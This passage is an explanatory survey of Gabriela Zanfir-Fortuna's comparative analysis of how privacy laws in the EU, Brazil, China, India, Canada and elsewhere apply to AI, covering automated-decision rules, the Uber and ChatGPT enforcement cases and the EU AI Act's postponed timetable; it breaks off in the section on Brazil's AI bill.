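# Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna's comparative writing on AI and privacy law around the world

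## Who Zanfir-Fortuna is and the EU laws she compares others with

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna is a data protection lawyer who leads global policy work at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington DC. Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. Since 2021 she has compared how countries apply that law to artificial intelligence (AI), and how some write new AI laws alongside it. She usually compares them with the European Union, which has a general privacy law called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a separate law for AI called the AI Act.

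She came to the subject through EU law. Her doctoral thesis was on the rights of people whose data others hold, and she has worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. She wrote the chapters on Articles 13, 14, 15, 21 and 82 in the Oxford University Press commentary on the GDPR (2020), edited by Kuner, Docksey and Bygrave. Those articles cover what organisations must tell people about the use of their data, the right to see that data, the right to object, and compensation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) staff page, *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, the EU's Court of Justice has referred to her work on the GDPR. She now coordinates FPF's offices and partners in Brussels, Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi.

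### FPF, its funding and the authorship of the texts

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) describes itself in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) as a "membership-focused" non-profit that serves senior privacy executives and speaks publicly for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy". It has more than 220 member organisations. Membership costs $10,000 for start-ups and non-profits, and a seat on the advisory board costs $25,000. The top level costs $100,000 or more and includes in-person management briefings and strategic guidance from FPF's leaders. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy also fund a research network on privacy-preserving data sharing through grants, and the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support FPF's programme on young people and schools. Since that money has other purposes, membership fees presumably fund most of the comparative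 legal work.

That matters to readers because the laws in question bind many of the companies involved with FPF. In 2024, the founding council of FPF's Center for AI included employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, along with regulators, academics and a state senator. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) stated that it keeps "complete control over projects and priorities" and is "not the policy voice of any group of companies". FPF's statement about itself is weak evidence of its independence, but much of what Zanfir-Fortuna claims concerns the text of public laws, which anyone can check.

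It can also be hard to tell whose view a text contains. Zanfir-Fortuna wrote some texts alone, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026: A Year at the Crossroads* (2026), a January forecast in which she argues that AI, a reopened GDPR and a growing body of related digital laws are straining data protection. She wrote others with colleagues. She, Katerina Demetzou and Sebastião Barros Vale wrote *The Thin Red Line*, a study of automated decisions that won a Council of Europe prize for best academic article, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's award announcement (2023). Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna (2023) wrote *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*, about the country's new privacy law.

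Some of her texts are compilations. For the Future of Privacy Forum's *What to Expect in Global Privacy in 2025* (2025), Zanfir-Fortuna asked FPF staff around the world what they expected and quoted them by name. Maria Badillo predicted that Latin American countries would make significant progress on AI laws, mainly under the influence of the EU AI Act. Josh Lee Kok Thong predicted a "possible cooling down" in the Asia-Pacific. Zanfir-Fortuna wrote the text around the quotes, including the opening claim about the GDPR's worldwide reach.

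### The GDPR

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since 2018. It covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, from collecting and storing it to analysing, sharing or deleting it, whatever technology the organisation uses. Lawyers call this technology neutrality, and it is why the GDPR could apply to chatbots that companies released years after its adoption.

Everything turns on the definition. Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and "identifiable" does most of the work. An organisation need not hold a name. A location history or a phone's advertising identifier counts too, if someone could work out whose it is by means that people are reasonably likely to use. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow this definition.)

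In her Future of Privacy Forum forecast for 2026, Zanfir-Fortuna describes broad agreement that developers process personal data when they train a large language model on it, and that the model's answers may contain some. It is still disputed whether the trained model itself, which holds numerical weights and no readable records, contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Zanfir-Fortuna finds this convoluted. She points out that the Board assessed the model as a whole, although the debate had been about the pieces of information inside it, and that it did not explore what a "personal" model would mean for people's rights. She saw no sign of the opinion in any regulatory action through 2025.

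An organisation that wants to use personal data needs a lawful ground, meaning a reason that the law accepts. The GDPR has six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's life
- a public task
- legitimate interests

AI developers often rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground, because they can hardly ask permission from everyone whose words appear on the web. The developer must name a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. If those people's interests or rights outweigh the developer's interest, the developer may not use this ground. Sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, also requires an exception.

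The balancing of interests is open to interpretation. In her Future of Privacy Forum forecast for 2025, Zanfir-Fortuna wrote that the Board had asked AI developers for an "unconditional opt-out from the outset" before they could rely on legitimate interests. That is a strict reading, since the Board's opinion lists such an opt-out only as an example of a measure that may help tip the balance in the developer's favour.

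People also have rights they can use directly against the organisation. They can obtain a copy of their data, have errors corrected, demand deletion in certain cases, take their data elsewhere and object to its use. Article 22 adds protection against decisions that software makes alone.

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Each EU country has at least one, and it must be independent of the government. These authorities can demand documents, order an organisation to stop, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

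### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act instead regulates AI as a product that companies put on the market, whether or not personal data is involved, and its duties increase with the risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the law classifies AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices in the highest risk category, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or school. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a post listed among Zanfir-Fortuna's, explains at some length that the bans apply to practices and leave the underlying technology legal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,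 whichever is higher. The same post reported no enforcement action under the bans a year after the first ones took effect.

High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because of what it is used for, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

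General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Providers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover began in August 2026, according to its explanation of its enforcement powers (2026).

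None of the high-risk rules apply yet. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a separate law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported. The dates as of December 2026 are as follows.

| Rules | Apply from | Date before the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
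| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No such ban |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
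| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. The record on standards supports this explanation. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and according to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

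The postponement also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A hiring tool that a company first sells in mid-2027 would have fallen under the rules on the old timetable, but on the new one it would be exempt until such a change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

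The GDPR still applies, because the AI Act "shall not affect" EU data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines* post concludes that complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. A credit-scoring system may avoid the AI Act's ban on social scoring and still break the GDPR, for example because the lender has no lawful ground for using the data. The two laws also differ in who enforces them. Many countries are splitting enforcement of the AI Act among several bodies. Ireland's draft law would have its central bank, workplace relations commission, media regulator and data protection authority each enforce parts of the prohibitions.

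### How far the GDPR spread

Zanfir-Fortuna bases her comparisons on the premise that other countries wrote their privacy laws with the GDPR in view. She put this most precisely in her Future of Privacy Forum forecast for 2026, where she wrote that the GDPR exported its philosophy and "much of the wording" of its definition of personal data to most data protection laws adopted or updated since 2016, "from California, to Brazil, to China, to India". She gives no count to support "most", but the four examples are easy to check.

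The laws of Brazil, China, India and California all rely on identifiability, the component Zanfir-Fortuna singles out, but only the first two use the EU phrase. Brazil's law of 2018 defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, which is almost word for word the EU definition. China's law of 2021 also uses the phrase, then expressly excludes anonymised information. India's act of 2023 uses its own wording, about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". California's law of 2018 differs more from the GDPR, because it covers information that someone could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, to a household as well as to a consumer, and the GDPR has no counterpart to the household.

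The phrase is also older than the GDPR. It appears in the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 and in the 1995 EU directive that the GDPR replaced. A legislature could have taken it from either, so matching words are weaker evidence of the GDPR's influence than they first appear. Zanfir-Fortuna herself calls the GDPR an upgrade of "1980s-style data protection laws".

The best-known theory of how EU rules spread is the "Brussels effect", a term coined in 2012 by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She argues that the EU market is too large for companies to abandon, and that running one product worldwide is often cheaper than running two, so firms apply the strictest rule everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. Microsoft did something similar in 2018, when it extended the GDPR's main individual rights to consumers around the world. Other governments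 may then adopt similar laws, which is the de jure effect, partly because firms that already bear the costs of compliance want their domestic rivals to bear them too.

Zanfir-Fortuna's premise is about statutes, so it falls under the de jure effect. Like Bradford, she claims that EU law has influenced other countries, and writes that the GDPR "successfully exported" its approach to their laws. But she does not explain in her two forecasts why legislatures adopted it. Corporate lobbying is one possible reason. Another is that the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, which gives governments a reason of their own to copy the GDPR's approach.

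She also qualifies the premise, writing in the Future of Privacy Forum forecast for 2025 of "GDPR-inspired laws (from a lesser to a bigger degree)". The degree matters because a legislature can borrow the GDPR's definition of personal data but leave out legitimate interests or the independent authority. AI developers in that country will then face a rather different law, even though its wording is familiar.

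## 2021 to 2023: how existing privacy laws were applied to AI

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, several countries' privacy laws already had rules on decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing a loan or suspending a courier. Zanfir-Fortuna and her colleagues at FPF wanted to find out how much those laws protected people. They argued that nobody could tell what gap a new AI law had to fill without knowing this.

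In July 2021, the Future of Privacy Forum's global privacy team presented preliminary results on a conference panel that Zanfir-Fortuna moderated. The Forum's *At the intersection of AI and Data Protection law* (2021) describes the team's comparison of seven jurisdictions. The EU, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and South Africa had general privacy laws in force, while China and India had only bills. The laws of the EU, Brazil and South Africa included a specific rule on automated decisions, as did China's draft.

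All seven defined personal data and its processing broadly enough to cover automated decisions. All seven also required some transparency, such as a right to see one's own data. Fairness rules varied more. The EU, South Korea and India included fairness as a principle, Brazil prohibited processing for discriminatory purposes, and China's bill had a "principle of sincerity".

The count has since changed to five of the seven. China kept the rule in the law it passed in August 2021, and South Korea added its own, which has applied since March 2024, but India's 2023 act has none.

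### What *The Thin Red Line* found

Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Barros Vale extended the comparison in *The Thin Red Line*, which examines how EU authorities had enforced the GDPR against automated decisions, then covers the privacy laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. All of these laws except Colombia's have a specific rule on automated decisions.

The three authors' main finding, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's award announcement, was that authorities had used the GDPR's general duties to protect people even where Article 22 did not apply. Article 22 covers a decision only if it is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Many systems fall outside it, for instance because an employee approves the result. But a company that scores or ranks people with software is still processing personal data, so it must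 have a lawful ground, tell people how it uses their data, treat them fairly and keep the data accurate. For riskier uses, it must also assess the effects beforehand.

In 2019, for example, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board for testing facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils, even though marking a pupil present is hardly a decision with a significant effect. The school had relied on consent, but the authority held that pupils could not freely refuse a request from their own school.

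Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna had gathered much of the European evidence a year earlier, in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Report* of May 2022. It drew on more than 70 cases from 18 European countries, the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Nineteen were court rulings, and the rest were decisions, opinions and guidance from authorities. The cases covered subjects such as exam proctoring, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. Courts and authorities looked at reporting lines and staff training, as well as the decision itself, to determine whether a human had really taken part in it.

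This is good evidence that the general duties can protect people, but it does not show how often they do, because published cases leave out everyone who never complained. For the six countries outside the EU, the finding is based mostly on the wording of their laws.

### Three rules compared

The specific rules in the EU, Brazil and China are broadly similar, but they differ in when they apply and what a person can demand under them.

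| | GDPR, Article 22 | LGPD, Article 20 | PIPL, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | An automated decision with a major influence on the person's rights and interests |
| Consequence | Prohibited, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Allowed, but the person can request a review | Allowed, but the person can refuse a decision made by automated means alone |
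| Explanation | Meaningful information about the logic involved, under Article 15 | Clear information on criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | A right to demand an explanation |
| Human review | Yes, when a contract or consent permits the decision | A review, with no mention of a human | No express right to one |

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, deliberately does not say whether a human must review automated decisions. The 2018 law originally provided for review by a natural person, but the government removed those words before it took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore them. The veto suggests that human review is not required, though Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasilia, said at FPF's 2021 panel that this was still unclear.

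Some duties in China's article apply without any threshold. Any company that makes automated decisions about people must be transparent and produce fair results, and it may not use those decisions to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. Neither the EU's Article 22 nor Brazil's Article 20 has an equivalent rule on pricing.

### Uber's matching of drivers to riders

Uber's matching system shows what the choice of trigger means in practice. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* describes how the system groups the closest drivers and passengers into a batch and finds the best pairings within it. A group of drivers, mostly from London, went to court in Amsterdam to find out how the system worked. If matching fell under Article 22, Uber would have to give them meaningful information about the system's logic.

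The district court accepted in 2021 that matching was solely automated, since no human takes part. The test also requires a legal or significant effect, and the drivers lost on that point. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the court held that they had not adequately explained why matching had such an effect on them.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that the court found that assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts all met the test. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, that the court required Uber to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber could protect some trade secrets, but it could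 not use them to withhold everything.

A driver in Brazil would probably have found it easier to show that the rules on automated decisions applied. The LGPD requires only that the decision affect the driver's interests, and matching determines which fares a driver can earn. On the wording alone, that should be enough, without the argument about significance that divided the Dutch courts. But the driver would get less protection, because Brazil's Article 20 does not prohibit automated matching. Uber would not need to fit into an exception, and it could perhaps answer a request for review by running another program. FPF wrote in 2021 that the Brazilian wording "seems to suggest a wider protection", which is true of the range of decisions covered but not of the rights the driver would have once covered.

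The same account needs correcting on the Dutch cases. Simon Hania, the panellist who summarised them, was Uber's data protection officer, and both Uber rulings he described had favoured the company. In the case about deactivated accounts, the district court had accepted that a human made the final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the Court of Appeal found that Uber had infringed Article 22 for three of the four drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court regarded the human reviews as merely symbolic. In October 2023 Uber incurred penalties of €584,000 for failing to comply.

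In Hania's other two examples, the companies had lost from the start. The ride-hailing company Ola had withheld money from drivers as a penalty for misconduct, and the district court treated this as an automated decision under Article 22. The Italian authority reached the same conclusion about the food delivery company Foodinho, whose software rated its couriers. The authority also found that the ratings were too inaccurate for how they were used, which breached a general duty. *The Thin Red Line* later emphasised this kind of reasoning.

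### Where the EU line now runs

In the Dutch appeal rulings, the Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš objected that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes. At least in the Netherlands, then, one of the transparency duties that FPF relied on could stop applying once a human signed off on the result. Austria's authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020.

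The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and sells them to banks, which decide on loans. The agency could say the bank made the decision, and the bank could say its staff did. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to the company that supplies the score, even if a human at the bank makes the final decision. Cooper (2025), in *EU AI Act and GDPR*, adds that someone who asks for their data is entitled to learn that automated decision-making took place and the logic behind it. In February 2025 the Court held that the company must therefore explain intelligibly how it actually used the person's data to reach the result.

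Authorities have also become less lenient. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) called it the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR and reported that Uber would appeal. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to another news report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber*.

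A Dutch class action, unlike the fine, concerns matching. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, the foundation Stichting WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 when it allocates rides and sets drivers' pay. A preliminary estimate that the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxera found that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures come from the claimant's side, but if a court accepts anything close to them, it will be hard to argue that matching and pricing have no significant effect.

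### ChatGPT and the authorities

Article 22 has little to do with a chatbot that writes text, so when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 the authorities had to rely on the general duties. Italy's authority was the first to act. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no lawful ground for training on personal data, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages. It set conditions on 11 April, and the service was back by 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

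Other regulators followed within months:

- Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April into whether OpenAI had people's consent, and three provincial authorities later joined.
- The European Data Protection Board set up a task force in April to coordinate the national authorities.
- Japan's authority warned OpenAI in June about collecting sensitive data without permission.
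- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating in July whether OpenAI had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively.
- South Korea's authority fined OpenAI about $3,000 in July for reporting a leak of users' data too late.

Zanfir-Fortuna surveyed eight such actions in August 2023. Only Italy and South Korea had taken enforcement action by then, and South Korea fined OpenAI over a late notice, not over how it had built its model. The eight also include the FTC's investigation of ChatGPT, which applied existing consumer protection law rather than data protection law. The US has no general federal data protection law.

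Including the FTC is nonetheless common, since it represents the US at meetings of the G7 countries' privacy authorities. In June 2023 those authorities issued a joint statement on generative AI and reminded developers that existing laws already applied. They asked for a legal basis for using personal data, particularly children's, and for safeguards against attacks that extract personal data from a model.

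### How the main cases ended

Italy's data protection authority later fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. This was the first GDPR fine on a generative AI developer, according to *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision* (Newman, 2026). The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

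The Tribunale di Roma did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, because it found that the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in one country normally answers to that country's authority for processing that affects people across borders. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Italian decision. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete by then. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board said that pending cases should move to the new lead authority. It also noted that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

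Canada's privacy regulators did decide the substantive questions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (6 May 2026) concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. More than 99% of the data for their initial training came from publicly accessible internet sources, including social media and discussion forums. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia authorities rejected this because much of the material was sensitive and people could not reasonably have expected anyone to train a model on it. Quebec's authority, applying a different law, found that OpenAI had not sufficiently documented that it had informed people or obtained consent where required.

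The remedies were mild given the findings. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI now filters names, phone numbers and other personal information out of training data, has retired the older models and will report to the authorities every quarter. The federal commissioner therefore considered the complaint conditionally resolved. Alberta and British Columbia considered it unresolved because their consent rules differ and OpenAI's models still depend on scraped data.

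### Did existing duties press harder than future AI laws?

In June 2023 Zanfir-Fortuna said that existing data protection duties were "more pressing than possible future AI legislation" because they already applied to AI systems in use. She was right about the timing. Italy's data protection authority changed how ChatGPT operated there within a month, while the AI Act's high-risk rules still do not apply in December 2026.

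It is less clear whether the duties also constrained companies much. Canada's investigation took three years, and by the end OpenAI had retired the models in question, which it might well have done anyway. The first complaint behind the Uber fine dates from 2020. The law firm ADVANT Nctm argues in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the authority's procedural defeat over the Italian fine amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

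European regulators issued only two fines over generative AI in three years, and the same Italian authority issued both. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which is too harsh because it counts only one of them. Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not* reports that Italy also fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot companion Replika, €5 million in April 2025.

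Zanfir-Fortuna has become more cautious about enforcement abroad. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI, a US company that scraped photographs of faces from the web, and have struggled to collect. She told Tech Policy Press in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* that enforcement is "virtually impossible without the support of local authorities" in the company's own country, which considerably qualifies a claim about duties "on all continents".

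Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, makes a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), arguing that existing privacy law falls far short of dealing with the problems AI causes. Much of it gives individuals rights and leaves them to protect themselves, but nobody can keep track of every company that scrapes their data or every inference that software draws from it. He also doubts that putting a human in charge of an automated decision makes it much better. Solove does not want to abandon privacy law, and thinks a reformed version would do much to address these problems.

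Zanfir-Fortuna claims that the law applies, and Solove could accept that while denying that it is adequate. The Canadian findings favor Solove's view on adequacy, at least for training data. OpenAI told the authorities that it could not feasibly remove a particular person's details from a trained model. Instead, it blocks those details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training, but only if it can verify that they belong to the person asking. Someone with a common name may learn only that the name appears somewhere in the training data. The right to deletion has applied to ChatGPT since its launch but has had almost no effect for such a person.

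## 2023 to 2025: where India, China, Brazil and US states depart from the EU

Neither India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDPA) nor China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 (PIPL) recognises legitimate interests, the legal ground AI developers in Europe often rely on to process personal data. Both laws have special rules for information that is already public, and these rules can matter more to a company that scrapes the web than the lack of a legitimate interests ground.

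Zanfir-Fortuna and two colleagues, Josh Lee Kok Thong and Dominic Paulger, edited the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* (2024), an analysis of the Indian law that names no author. It appeared before the government had issued the detailed rules that the act needed to work. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) have since answered some of the questions in the analysis.

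### India: consent with large exceptions

The DPDPA allows personal data to be used on two grounds, consent and "certain legitimate uses". The second sounds like the EU's legitimate interests but is much narrower, covering only listed situations such as medical emergencies, disasters, employment, government benefits, and data that someone volunteered for a particular purpose. A bank that wanted to train a model on its customers' records would probably need each customer's consent. The final Rules require a consent request to include an itemised description of the data, the specific purpose, and a way to withdraw consent that is about as easy as giving it.

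These terms would make scraping nearly impossible, but the act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. Developers need no consent to use such data, and people have no right under the act to have it corrected or erased. In its analysis, the Future of Privacy Forum calls this a "blanket exemption" and asks whether it still holds if someone deletes a post after a company has copied it, a question the Rules do not address.

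A second exemption covers research, archiving and statistics, as long as the organisation follows government standards and does not use the data to make decisions about a particular person. In its analysis, FPF asked whether private companies could use the exemption and called for clear technical and ethical standards. The standards that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published with the Rules are general. Organisations must use only the data they need, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, secure it and delete it when the work is done. The standards do not require ethical review, define research or limit it to universities. A company could therefore argue that developing a model is research, and if that argument succeeded, the consent requirement would rarely apply to training data.

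The act also has a narrower scope abroad than the GDPR. It covers a foreign company only if the processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, whereas the GDPR also covers companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. An earlier Indian bill, withdrawn in 2022, would have covered profiling from abroad. Under the act, a foreign firm that built a facial recognition database from Indians' photographs and sold it only outside India would probably have no legal duties to the people pictured.

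Organisations that the government designates as "significant data fiduciaries" have the heaviest duties. In designating them, the government can consider the volume and sensitivity of their data, the risk to people's rights, public order, state security and "risk to electoral democracy". A designated organisation must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor, and assess the effects of its processing. The Rules require the audit and assessment every year. They also require the organisation to check that its algorithmic software is not likely to put people's rights at risk, which is the closest they come to an AI rule. FPF had criticised the act for setting no numerical thresholds for designation, and the Rules set none either. The government can also exempt some organisations, including start-ups, from duties such as giving notice.

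Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* identifies one significant change from the draft Rules. Organisations must now keep personal data and logs of its processing for at least a year, even if the user deletes their account. The schedule that sets out the purposes of this retention also lists when the government may demand information from companies. FPF's 2024 analysis predates this duty, which is in tension with the GDPR's principle of keeping data no longer than necessary.

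The duties on AI developers do not apply until 13 May 2027. Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that in August the ministry's top civil servant ruled out an extension. Companies offering to manage people's consents can now apply for registration with the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the act, but the Board has no members to consider the applications, Rijo (2026) notes in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. The government had still not finalised the appointments on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

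The largest companies will also face smaller fines than in Europe, because India's caps do not rise with turnover. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) gives a maximum of 2.5 billion rupees for poor security and 500 million rupees, roughly $5 million, for violations without a specific penalty, which would normally include using data without consent. India is unlikely to fill the gaps with an AI law soon, since the government does not foresee one, according to Kazia and Kittane's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* (2026).

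### One public profile under five laws

A company might copy a woman's public social media profile, including her name, job, photographs and posts, to train a language model. The Future of Privacy Forum analysis compares the relevant rules in India, Singapore, China, Canada and the EU, which give quite different results when applied to her own posts.

| Law | Does the company need her consent? | What else must it do? |
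|---|---|---|
| India, DPDPA (from May 2027) | No | Nothing under this act |
| Singapore, Personal Data Protection Act | No | Meet the act's other duties, such as security |
| China, PIPL | No, within a "reasonable scope", unless she clearly refuses or the effect on her rights is major | Meet the law's other duties, such as transparency and security |
| Canada, federal private-sector privacy law | Yes | Meet all the usual duties |
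| EU, GDPR | No, if it can rely on legitimate interests | Inform her unless that takes disproportionate effort, and respect her rights, including the right to object |

The answer under Indian law changes if her friends have commented about her on the page. She did not publish their remarks, so the act covers them and the company would need consent. A scraper would have to separate those remarks from what she published herself, which is hard to do across millions of profiles.

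Article 13 of China's privacy law allows companies to use, "within a reasonable scope", information that a person has disclosed or that someone else has lawfully disclosed. Article 27, as Creemers and Webster translate it in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), lets the person refuse this use and requires consent if it would have a major effect on them. Neither article specifies whether training a model is within a reasonable scope.

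Canada exempts public information from consent only if it belongs to a category listed in a 2000 regulation, such as telephone directories or court records. The regulation does not cover social media profiles. In the OpenAI case, the federal authority also rejected the argument that people implicitly consent by posting in public.

FPF's claim that the GDPR has no "tailored rules" for public data is slightly too strong, because one of the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". If the woman discusses her illness in a public post, the company may be able to use that exception. It would still need a lawful ground, and the exception would not cover what her friends wrote about her health.

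### China: a privacy law with AI rules on top

According to a news report, *China pushes through data protection law that applies cross border*, Zanfir-Fortuna wrote the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) with Clarisse Girot and Hunter Dorwart. The three write that the drafters of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) used the GDPR as a reference, and that the two laws have similar definitions, rights and roles for companies. China's earlier rules had centred on consent, and the PIPL put several other legal grounds for processing data on an equal footing with it. They noted that legitimate interests was not among these grounds and thought later regulations might add something similar.

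Their explainer is stricter than the law on public data. It says companies should ask for consent before using such data for any purpose other than the one it was published for, a test that Article 27 does not contain. Hardly anyone who posted online before 2022 did so to train a chatbot, so under this reading AI developers would need consent for nearly all training on public data.

The explainer also identifies two larger departures from the EU. The first is the role of national security throughout the rules on sending data abroad. China can blacklist foreign organisations that harm its citizens' data rights or national security, and can retaliate against countries that discriminate against it. The second is enforcement. The PIPL creates no independent authority, and the main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content. The PIPL's reach abroad,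 however, is closer to the GDPR's than that of India's act, since it covers foreign companies that analyse or assess the activities of people in China.

The same agency leads on China's AI rules, which came after the explainer. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Companies must also register algorithms that could influence public opinion. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. Developers must train on data from lawful sources and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Article 27 therefore applies again to the company's use of the woman's profile.

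The measures also require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The EU has no equivalent political control of output. China has regulated one technology at a time, whereas the EU AI Act covers AI in general. A Chinese chatbot company also deals mainly with one agency on both privacy and content.

### Brazil: an AI bill built around the privacy law

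Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, is closer to the GDPR than the Indian or Chinese law, and does include legitimate interests as a legal basis. Its AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would supplement the LGPD. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe the text that a Senate committee approved in December 2024. Both work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that helped with the original draft and publicly supported the bill.

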